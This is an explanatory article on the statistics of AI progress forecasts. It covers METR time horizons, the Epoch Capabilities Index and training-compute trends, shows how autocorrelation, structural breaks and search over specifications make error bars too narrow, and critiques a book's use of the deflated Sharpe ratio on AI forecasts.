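# Non-stationary AI progress data and the limits of statistical corrections

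## The progress series and the statistical terms

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rest on extrapolation. A researcher takes a quantity measured across successive AI models, such as the computing power used to train them, estimates how fast it has grown, and extends that growth into the future. The estimated growth rate needs an error bar, a range that shows how far off it may be, and the practical question is how wide to make it. In January 2026, METR (2026), a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that one progress measure had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161 days. Extended over three years, the two ends of this seemingly narrow range give levels about elevenfold apart.

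The textbook formulas for error bars suit surveys and repeated laboratory measurements, where every observation is an independent draw from a population that stays the same. Progress data trend upward, developers build on one another's work, and the pace may change. Statisticians call such series non-stationary. Corrections exist, but they also require data, and the samples are small.

### What counts as one observation

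Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each observation is one model, dated by its release. Developers rarely publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware and the length of the training run, or from the size of the model and its training data. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, publishes such estimates for several hundred models. The sample is much smaller for the frontier series, which includes only models that set a new record when they were released.

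Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Each observation is a model's training compute and performance, so efficiency has to be inferred by comparing models. If a 2025 model matches a 2023 model with a tenth of the compute, efficiency has risen tenfold between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the growth of efficiency from a collection of 179 models, but this kind of estimate can use only models with known training compute.

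METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times human professionals on a set of software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Each observation therefore summarises hundreds of runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity.

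These observations are few. METR had estimated time horizons for 33 models on its first set of 170 tasks. When it moved to 228 tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14, of which 11 had been state of the art. METR's public data had grown to 26 models when Nguyen and Fithian analysed them, ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

The new tasks also changed METR's existing estimates, lowering the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57% and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a further round of METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. That update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because a new suite is in effect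 a new measuring instrument, anyone who combines old and new estimates in one series has to check that they are on the same scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI). Ho and colleagues, who set out the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope for that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates all the values of C, D and α together, which puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. In late 2025 the data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible. Epoch keeps updating the index, so the count has presumably grown since.

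None of the four series comes at regular intervals, because developers choose when to release models. METR's timetable makes the spacing more irregular. The update log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has new models on two consecutive days in February 2026 and a gap of 72 days between April and June 2025. METR also skips some releases for lack of capacity. On the same page, it names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without an estimate, and warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable systems.

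### Why analysts take logarithms

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a 50% time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. On a linear scale, the early steps are invisible and the last few models dominate every average. In base-2 logarithms, each doubling counts as one unit, and the total increase is about 11.7 units. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, which is how Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains METR's chart to general readers. The data also give some support for using a logarithmic scale, since METR found that an exponential curve fitted models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

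The same reasoning applies to compute and efficiency, which also grow by factors. The ECI needs no logarithm because its frontier already rises roughly in a straight line. Ho and colleagues found that one unit on their original capability scale, which Epoch rescales for the published index, corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by about 40.

A log scale shows equal multiplicative increases as equal distances, even when some are harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. By their estimate, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some apparent speedups and slowdowns on the chart could therefore come from the scale.

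Logarithms also leave the trend in place, and a trending level has no fixed mean to estimate. If the base-2 log of the horizon rises by 0.75 units a quarter, the average of the first 21 quarterly values is the level at the middle of that window. Adding 20 more quarters raises the average by 7.5 units, a factor of about 180 in the horizon itself, so the average does not converge as data accumulate. The usual remedy is to subtract each value from the next and study the increments, whose average is the growth rate and may well be stable.

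### The worked series

The worked series is invented to make the arithmetic easier to follow. It has 21 quarterly time horizons in base-2 logarithms, which give 20 quarterly increments. The increments have a mean of 0.75 doublings, or one doubling every four months, which is close to METR's estimate of the pace since 2023. Their standard deviation is 0.5 doublings, so a quarter with 0.25 or 1.25 doublings would not be unusual.

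The series is evenly spaced for convenience. An analyst might get even spacing from real data by taking the best model available at the end of each quarter. A quarter without a new record would then count as an increment of zero.

The classical standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations:

0.5 / √20 = 0.112 doublings per quarter.

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.53 to 0.97 doublings per quarter. Dividing three months by each end gives a doubling time between about 3.1 and 5.7 months. Expressed as yearly growth, the range runs from a factor of 4.4 to a factor of almost 15. (With so few observations a careful analyst would use 2.09 in place of 1.96, from Student's t distribution, and get 3.0 to 5.8 months. This is a minor repair.)

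The increments add up to the last level minus the first, here 15 doublings, so their mean, the growth rate, depends only on those two levels. The 19 levels between them affect only the standard deviation.

### What has to be true for that range to hold

The calculation is valid if the 20 increments are independent and identically distributed (iid), which means that they all come from the same distribution and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Rolls of a single die are iid. If the increments in the worked series were iid, a very fast quarter would not change the odds for the next quarter.

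A weaker condition is that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the dependence between neighbouring values do not change over time. An example is daily temperatures in a steady climate, measured as departures from the seasonal normal. Warm days tend to follow warm days, so the departures are not independent, but this tendency is the same from year to year. Stationary data can support a valid error bar if the formula accounts for the dependence.

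Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. Rho is the correlation between each value and the one just before it. If rho is 0.5 and this quarter's growth is 0.4 doublings above average, the best simple guess for next quarter is 0.2 doublings above average.

Positively autocorrelated data contain less information than their number suggests. In an extreme case, someone makes 10 independent measurements and enters each one twice. The spreadsheet has 20 rows, but the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, is still 10. Using 20 in the standard error formula makes the error bar too narrow by a factor of √2. If the correlation fades geometrically (rho at one step, rho squared at two, and so on), the effective sample size of n observations is roughly n(1 − rho)/(1 + rho). With a rho of 0.5, 20 observations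 have an effective sample size of about 6.7.

Dependence also arises within the measurement of a single model. METR's original curve fit corresponds to a statistical model in which each task run succeeds or fails independently of the others. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", but add that it does not necessarily make the fitted curves wrong.

Two further terms describe how a series with a trend responds to shocks. A trend-stationary series follows a fixed trend line plus stationary deviations, so shocks fade. A random walk with drift adds an average step plus a random shock each period, and the shocks are permanent. Suppose a new model lands half a doubling above the expected level. If progress is trend-stationary, the lead fades and the forecast for the distant future doesn't change. If progress is a random walk with drift, every later value shifts up by half a doubling,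 and at the pace of the worked series each future milestone arrives two months earlier. The two types of series can look similar over 20 quarters.

A structural break is a date at which the growth rate or another parameter of a series changes. METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a possible break. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express says that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, on the company's version of the ECI, have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval excludes 1, it is evidence of a change. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how the analysts chose the date, because searching the same data for the most dramatic split makes it easy to find an apparent break.

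A break can make an error bar useless without making it look odd. The worked series could instead have grown by 0.5 doublings a quarter for its first ten quarters and by 1.0 for its last ten, with enough scatter around both rates to give the same overall standard deviation. The mean would still be 0.75, and the 95% range for the doubling time would still be 3.1 to 5.7 months. That range would exclude both true doubling times, which would be six months in the first half and three months in the second.

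### Three quantities an error bar may describe

Published intervals about AI progress refer to different things, and readers easily take one for another.

Some of the statistical terms describe one model's score. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. The interval is so wide because METR's suite had few tasks that were too hard for the model. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had an estimated horizon of a little over five hours. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown to nearly seven hours, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6. Lee concludes that nobody can tell from such data whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. That seems right for this one model, though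 several high results in a row would be harder to dismiss.

Other intervals describe the past growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A growth rate can be much more certain than any of the scores behind it. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AIs, all the horizons will be too high by a similar factor, and the slope will hardly change. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust their trend more than any one model's horizon.

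A forecast interval is for a future value, so it has to account for whatever happens between now and then. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In the worked series, the expected gain over one year is three doublings. Uncertainty about the growth rate alone contributes 4 × 0.112 = 0.45 doublings of standard error, for a 95% range of about 0.9 doublings either way. But there will also be shocks in each of the four quarters. If those are iid with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the combined standard error is √(0.2 + 1.0) = 1.1 doublings, and the range grows to about 2.1 doublings either way. The horizon a year later could then be anything from 1.8 to 35 times today's, even though the doubling time seemed to be known to within a month or two.

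Even that assumes the future horizon can be measured exactly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best measured horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, with Opus 4.6 measured at about 12 hours, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The measurement used to resolve such a forecast will have its own interval. If that interval is as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, it will span 3.6 doublings, nearly as many as the 4.3 in the one-year forecast range of the worked series.

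## The variance formula from finance and its use on AI forecasts

Finance has been correcting overly narrow error bars for longer than AI forecasting has. Its usual performance statistic is the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return above a benchmark by the standard deviation of its returns. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) applies one of finance's corrections for this ratio to forecasts of AI progress. Saks is an engineer who builds trading systems, and he self-published the book without peer review.

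Anyone can compute the same ratio for a progress series by using its increments as the returns and zero as the benchmark. For the worked series, the ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5.

### Deriving the variance

The returns have true mean μ and true variance σ², so the true ratio SR is μ/σ. If the returns were not identically distributed, there would be no single μ and σ to estimate. An analyst with T observations estimates the ratio as m/s, where m is the sample mean and s² is the sample variance. The derivation takes four steps.

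1. Independence makes the variance of a sum equal to the sum of the variances, because the covariances between periods are zero. Identical distribution makes each of those variances σ². The variance of m is therefore σ²/T.
2. The sample variance is roughly an average of squared deviations, so the same two assumptions apply to it. Its variance is (μ₄ − σ⁴)/T, where μ₄ is the expected fourth power of a deviation from the mean. In a normal distribution μ₄ is 3σ⁴, which gives 2σ⁴/T.
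3. The errors in m and s² may be related. Under independence and identical distribution their covariance is μ₃/T, where μ₃ is the expected cube of a deviation. A normal distribution is symmetric, so μ₃ is zero.
4. In a large sample both errors are small, and the ratio responds to them almost in a straight line. It changes by 1/σ for each unit of error in the mean and by −μ/(2σ³) for each unit of error in the variance. Squaring these slopes and multiplying them by the two variances gives

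(1/σ²)(σ²/T) + (μ²/4σ⁶)(2σ⁴/T) = (1 + SR²/2)/T.

For the worked series, the variance is (1 + 1.125)/20 = 0.106. The standard error is its square root, about 0.33, so the 95% range for the ratio is 0.86 to 2.14.

More than half of that variance comes from the SR²/2 term, which reflects uncertainty about the scatter. In finance this term is often negligible. For a strategy with a daily ratio of 0.1, or about 1.6 a year, it is only 0.005, compared with the 1 it is added to. Progress series rise in almost every period, so their ratios are large, and errors in measuring the scatter matter much more. Twenty observations are also few for a formula that assumes a large sample.

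### Skewness, kurtosis and the question of credit

If the returns aren't normal, μ₃ and μ₄ have to stay in the formula. Analysts usually write them as skewness, γ₃ = μ₃/σ³, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, γ₄ = μ₄/σ⁴, which measures how heavy the tails are. The variance becomes

[1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4]/T.

A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, which brings back the simpler formula.

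Negative skewness, which is common in finance because of crashes, widens the error bar. Progress increments may well have positive skewness, with several quiet quarters and an occasional jump. A sample that happens to contain many jumps then has both a high mean and a high standard deviation, and the two errors partly cancel in the ratio. With a kurtosis of 4.5, the standard error for the worked series falls from 0.33 to 0.27 if the skewness is 1 and rises to 0.47 if it is −1. Twenty observations are too few to tell which applies, since the sample skewness has a standard error of about 0.5 even for normal data.

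The formula above uses raw kurtosis. Many authors subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution. In that convention the variance is [1 + SR²/2 − γ₃SR + γ₄SR²/4]/T, the version that Saks uses. The two versions are equivalent, but putting an excess kurtosis of 0 into the raw formula gives a standard error of 0.15 for the worked series, less than half the correct value.

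Saks credits the skewness and kurtosis terms to Andrew Lo's 2002 article *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, but finance writers usually attribute them to Elmar Mertens's 2002 comment on that article. Lo's own contribution is more relevant to progress data, because in addition to the iid formula, his article also gives one for returns that are stationary but not iid.

Later work has extended the formula. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) write in *Sharpe Ratio Inference* that inference based on the ratio is still "routinely flawed". Their *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* traces the flaws to five errors, including assuming normal returns and ignoring the required sample size. They also adjust their test for autocorrelation, as Portfolio Optimizer's *The Sharpe Stability Ratio* notes. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, López de Prado, Porcu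 and colleagues (2026) derived a variance formula for returns with clustered volatility. Their derivation assumes a strictly stationary process, and a structural break would violate that condition.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Suppose a trader runs 100 worthless strategies on past prices (a backtest) and reports the best one. Its Sharpe ratio will look good by luck alone. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado designed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for this. It compares the reported ratio with the best result expected from luck and uses the variance formula to judge the difference.

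Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gives the threshold as

SR₀ = √V · [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

N is the number of trials and V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those trials. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. The bracket approximates the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, from about 1.6 for 10 trials to 2.5 for 100 and 3.3 for 1,000. Multiplying by √V rescales it to match the spread of the strategies' ratios.

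The last step turns the distance from the threshold into a probability:

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)).

Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a given point. A value above 0.95 conventionally counts as evidence that the result is more than the luck of the search. Treating that value as the probability that the strategy works is another of the five errors that López de Prado and colleagues list.

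Suppose the analyst behind the worked series tried 36 specifications whose ratios varied only by chance. With a true ratio of zero, the variance formula gives V = 1/20. The bracket is about 2.15, so the threshold is 2.15/√20 = 0.48. The observed ratio of 1.5 is well above this threshold, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.999.

### From backtests to AI forecasts

A forecaster also chooses whether to start the trend in, say, 2019 or 2023, and whether to include all models or only the frontier. Saks argues that anyone who tries several versions and publishes one, without checking it on later data, is like a trader with an untested backtest. The comparison has some merit, because the choice of window alone can change a doubling time a good deal, and an interval computed for one window does not account for that choice.

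He accepts that the iid formula doesn't carry over unchanged, because growing training compute and improving algorithmic efficiency each add a trend to the data. He adds that progress comes in autocorrelated clusters, since a new architecture or training method tends to lift several benchmarks together.

The first two reasons apply to levels and are much weaker for increments. The worked series has a steep trend, but its increments could be iid if the growth rate stays the same. When one method lifts ten benchmarks at once, the ten scores aren't independent observations, but that doesn't show whether fast progress this quarter predicts fast progress next quarter. Saks is still right that positive autocorrelation makes the iid variance too small. His remedy is the stationary bootstrap, which his own simulations failed to validate for such short series.

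Forecasts have no returns, so he also needs a substitute for the Sharpe ratio, and he proposes five candidates. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Log-loss penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happened. Calibration error compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. The fifth, which he calls the capability-Sharpe, is a ratio computed from residuals, the gaps between the data and a fitted growth curve.

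The first four compare a forecast with what happened, as a score for forecasts should. But the arrival of human-level AI is a single event that hasn't been observed, so they can't be applied to forecasts of it. Saks suggests scoring forecasts of smaller events, such as when AIs will pass a given benchmark score.

The six entries in his main table are Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might become transformative, her 2022 revision of that report, METR's time horizons, a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, and a study of training compute led by Jaime Sevilla.

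| Forecast | Statistic chosen | Estimated number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Interval coverage | 7 to 189 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Brier score | 18 to 69 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Brier score | 18 to 296 |
| METR, 2025 | Capability-Sharpe | No estimate |
| Grace, 2018 | Calibration error | 10 to 126 |
| Sevilla, 2022 | Capability-Sharpe | 6 to 64 |

The columns for kurtosis and the deflated Sharpe ratio itself are empty in all six rows. Saks marks them as waiting for data that he still has to extract or construct. A companion table on the probability that a forecast is overfitted contains numbers close to 0.5. Saks explains that a forecaster without skill would get these scores, so they are a baseline rather than a finding about the forecasts.

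### How the 1.285 came about

A later chapter gives a result for Aschenbrenner's essay. Aschenbrenner added up expected gains from compute, algorithms and better ways of using models, and estimated a total of about five orders of magnitude between 2023 and 2027. He thought that would be enough for AI systems to do the work of an AI researcher. Before computing anything, Saks registered a prediction that the deflated Sharpe ratio would make the forecast's 95% interval at least 2.3 times as wide. The calculation made it 1.285 times as wide. Saks reports the failed prediction in his foreword and attributes it to his own overconfident guess, but maintains that the method worked.

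Aschenbrenner never published an interval, so Saks constructed one, 2025 to 2029, from the range of growth assumptions in Aschenbrenner's essay. He set the ratio at 2.5, the sample at 12 years and the number of trials at 36.39, the geometric mean of 7 and 189. These inputs gave a threshold of 2.1519 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.7151. The new interval runs from 2025 to 2030.14, an increase in width from 4 years to 5.14.

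These figures are enough to work out how the method turns a probability into years. The widening factor is 2 minus the deflated Sharpe ratio, here 2 − 0.715 = 1.285. The deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability and can't be negative, so the factor can't exceed 2. No forecast, however overfitted, could have produced the predicted 2.3. The failed prediction is therefore no evidence about Aschenbrenner's forecast, and it points to a problem in the method as well as the guess.

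The rule also moves the centre of the interval later by exactly as much as it adds to each side, so the lower end stays at 2025 whatever the deflated Sharpe ratio is, and all the added uncertainty is on the late side. But a forecaster can also err by predicting progress that is too slow, as Cotra thought she had in January 2026.

The threshold also looks wrong. The value 2.1519 is the bracketed term in the formula for SR₀, without the factor √V. Omitting √V amounts to assuming that the ratios of the alternative forecasts have a standard deviation of 1. Saks's own description of the formula for many trials divides by √T, which would supply the missing scale. If the alternatives differed only by chance, √V would be about 1/√12 and the threshold would be 0.62. The deflated Sharpe ratio would then be 0.999, and the interval would hardly widen.

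The result also doesn't correct for dependence. The book's best-known number, 0.7151, follows exactly from the iid formula with normal residuals and 12 observations, even though the book argues at length that progress data aren't iid.

(A further step adds regulatory delay, which brings the total widening to 1.54. That is an assumption about how quickly countries will let companies deploy AI, so it doesn't repair the statistics.)

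### Mean divided by volatility as a score for forecasts

The ratio of 2.5 affects the result most and has the weakest basis. Saks says it comes from the residuals of yearly growth rates, but also that it mirrors the value in an invented example from an earlier chapter.

Residuals from an ordinary least-squares fit with an intercept (a constant term) can't produce such a number. The intercept makes the residuals average exactly zero, so the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation is zero for every series. His verbal description of the statistic allows two other readings.

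In the worked series, the numerator of the ratio is the average growth rate itself. In finance it makes sense to test against a ratio of zero, because that describes a strategy that earns nothing for its risk. In a progress series, a ratio of zero means no progress, which hardly anyone defends. The average growth rate in the worked series is 6.7 standard errors above zero (1.5 × √20). Rejecting zero growth shows that AI has improved, but it is little evidence that AI will keep improving at the same rate. If the growth rate doubled halfway through, as in the break described earlier, the ratio would still be 1.5, and a forecast based on the average would already be too slow.

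On the other reading, the numerator is the average forecast error on later data. A large ratio would then mean that the forecaster keeps missing in the same direction. The deflated Sharpe ratio treats high values as good, so a biased forecaster would score well.

The ratio also depends on the unit of time. If the increments of the worked series are iid, grouping its 20 quarters into 5 years gives a yearly mean of 3 doublings and a standard deviation of 1, which doubles the ratio to 3. A correctly scaled threshold would rise as well. If the threshold stays fixed at 2.15, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.03 for the quarterly data and 0.77 for the yearly data, so Saks's rule would widen the same forecast by a factor of 1.97 using quarterly data and 1.23 using yearly data.

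### Counting the trials

The correction works best when software records every trial. Gencay built a system in which language models design trading strategies and a ledger records each one they evaluate, so N and V can be taken directly from the ledger. In searches of up to 100 candidates, none of the models' strategies passed the full evaluation, although simple passive investments did. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, also logged every variant in their study of whether AI models can trade on company news. The trading conditions they selected on two quarters of data reached Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8, but failed on a later period held out from the search.

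AI forecasters keep no such record. Saks uses the number of variants a forecaster disclosed as the lower bound for N. For the upper bound, he uses citations, publication rates and compute budgets as indirect measures of how much searching the research community did. He calls the resulting estimates speculative, which seems fair, since citations don't show how many versions of a forecast someone tried before choosing one.

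METR's researchers varied their methodological choices 10,000 times and published the spread of results. Saks counts these as about 10,000 disclosed trials, far more than his upper bounds allow, so his rules flag an anomaly and suppress the estimate. But METR ran them to show how much its conclusion depends on the method, not to pick the most impressive result. Counting them as a search would penalise a forecaster for openness, even though Saks praises METR for this analysis elsewhere in the book.

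The formula requires the number of versions considered for publication, and it assumes that the forecaster published the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. The forecaster may instead have chosen the version with the most plausible assumptions or the most dramatic date. The expected maximum of N Sharpe ratios doesn't describe either choice.

An error in N has a limited effect on the threshold because the bracket grows slowly. It only doubles, from about 1.4 to 2.7, as N rises from 7 to 189, the range for Aschenbrenner. An error in √V changes the threshold by the same proportion, and nobody has a list of rejected forecasts from which to calculate √V.

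A simpler way to deal with the search is to test the trend on data that arrived after it was published. Gencay points out that a hypothesis fixed before the data arrive needs almost no deflation. Kwa and colleagues published METR's trend in 2025, so researchers can test it on models released since then without estimating how many curves the team tried first.

### Search and dependence need separate corrections

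The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the search through its threshold and for dependence through its standard error. An analyst who fits one curve, chosen in advance, to autocorrelated data has no search to correct for, but the error bar can still be far too narrow. With a rho of 0.5, the range for the growth rate of the worked series should be about 1.7 times as wide. An analyst who tries 100 curves on independent data has the right standard error for each but may still publish a lucky one. More data per curve would reduce that luck, but widening the interval would leave it centred on the same lucky estimate.

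Correcting for the number of trials and correcting for dependence between results fix different problems, so neither can replace the other. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used future prices, and its Sharpe ratio of 35 easily passed the deflation test, which adjusts for the number of trials and not for that flaw. Similarly, a progress series whose neighbouring results depend on each other could pass a high threshold for search and still have an error bar that is much too narrow.

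Treating dependent data as iid can even bias the estimate itself. *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios* (2025) examines portfolios that are repeatedly refitted to recent returns. Reshuffling the returns to create more test samples breaks the link between the fitting period and the test period. The bounds on the resulting bias depend strongly on the lag-one autocorrelation. Reshuffling past AI progress data to test a forecasting method could introduce the same kind of bias.

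Neither correction accounts for measurement error. The standard formula treats each return as known, but a portfolio built on predicted returns is also subject to prediction errors. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) shows that these errors can invalidate the usual confidence intervals. Adding more stocks doesn't always help, because the predictions may rely on features the stocks share. Similarly, METR's time horizons share errors because they are measured on common tasks.

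## Trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Most forecasts of AI progress extrapolate two inputs, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Both grow too fast for any formula that assumes a fixed mean. Analysts can fit a trend line, subtract it and study the residuals. This works if the growth rate is constant and the two inputs can be measured separately, but there are reasons to doubt both conditions.

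### From one model to a growth rate

Some developers publish the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is roughly 6ND. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3 × 10²³.

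If a developer keeps those numbers secret, analysts can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that peak the chips reach, and the duration of the run. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of it for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The share and the duration are often guesses, so an estimate can easily be off by a factor of two, or about five months of growth at the current pace.

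Errors of that size have little effect on an estimated growth rate if they are unrelated to a model's date, because they add scatter around the trend line without changing its slope. They would change the slope if, for example, analysts underestimated training compute for recent models with few published details but estimated it correctly for older, open ones.

The growth rate comes from a regression of log compute on publication date. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in this rate by resampling its models with replacement 1,000 times and refitting the line to each sample. This ordinary bootstrap treats the models as independent.

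### Growth rates by era

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fits such lines to 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, close to Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months. The paper also identifies a separate group of large models, starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as systems on the existing trend. Compute within this group doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

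The first of these rates is based on 19 models and the last on 16. Sevilla and colleagues picked the large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a threshold for how far a model stood out from others of its time. A slightly different selection, of 19 large models, gave a doubling time of 10.7 months, but the upper end of the interval rose from 17 months to almost 26.

Earlier analysts had less data and reached very different estimates of how fast training compute was growing. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years for the period from 2018 to 2020. Over three years, compute would grow about 1,500-fold at the first rate and less than threefold at the second. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and the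 assumption of a single trend where there may have been two.

By May 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates, and the growth rate still depended on which models were included. Training compute for notable models of all kinds had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, compared with 5.3 times for models that were among the ten largest when released. Compute for notable language models had grown 9.5 times a year since June 2017, but they started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. Among the largest language models, growth slowed to about 5 times a year around mid-2020.

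Epoch also tested whether a line with a kink describes the data better than a straight one. It used the Bayesian information criterion, which is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters. For notable models, the straight line scored better by 6 points. For the ten largest, the kinked line scored better by 38 points, and it did so in all 1,000 resamples. The kink is in early 2018, when growth slowed to 3.3 times a year. Leaving out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, raises the later rate to 4.2. Over five years, total growth at these two rates differs by a factor of more than three.

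The agreement among all the resamples probably overstates the evidence for a slowdown. The observations aren't independent, because a model gets into the top ten only by comparison with its predecessors, and Epoch searched for the break date that fitted best. A slowdown of some kind is likely, but its date and the rate after it are uncertain, and Epoch calls them not robust.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. This rate agrees with two other figures in *Trends in AI*. Training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the chip performance a dollar buys rises by a factor of 1.49 a year. Together, these imply that compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year.

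Epoch extrapolated training compute from GPT-3 at a growth rate of 4 times a year, which gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023. This is close to Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, which Google unveiled that month, but Epoch took the rate from data that include the models it was supposed to predict. A forecaster in 2020 would have had only the earlier data. Fits to data up to June 2020 gave growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates lead to anything from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2023. That range includes Gemini Ultra, but its upper end is 15 times its lower end.

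Chip sales also give a reason to expect another kink. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter now grows about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If that rate holds and the largest training runs keep growing 5 times a year, their share of new computing power must double every year, which would multiply it by 16 in four years. Epoch AI thinks the trends look set to continue through 2030.

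### Mean and variance depend on the window

The mean and variance of a trending series both depend on the dates the analyst picks, as in the worked series. If observations lie evenly along a rising line, their mean is the midpoint of the line and their standard deviation is the total rise divided by √12. The values below come from applying these formulas to the lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all their models, with the standard deviation in powers of ten.

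| Window | Models | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) | Midpoint (FLOP) | Standard deviation from the trend alone | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁹ | 2.8 | 21.3 months |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 | 5.6 months |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10²² | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 | 5.7 months |
| 2016–2022 | 79 | 10¹⁹ to 5 × 10²² | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 | 6.7 months |

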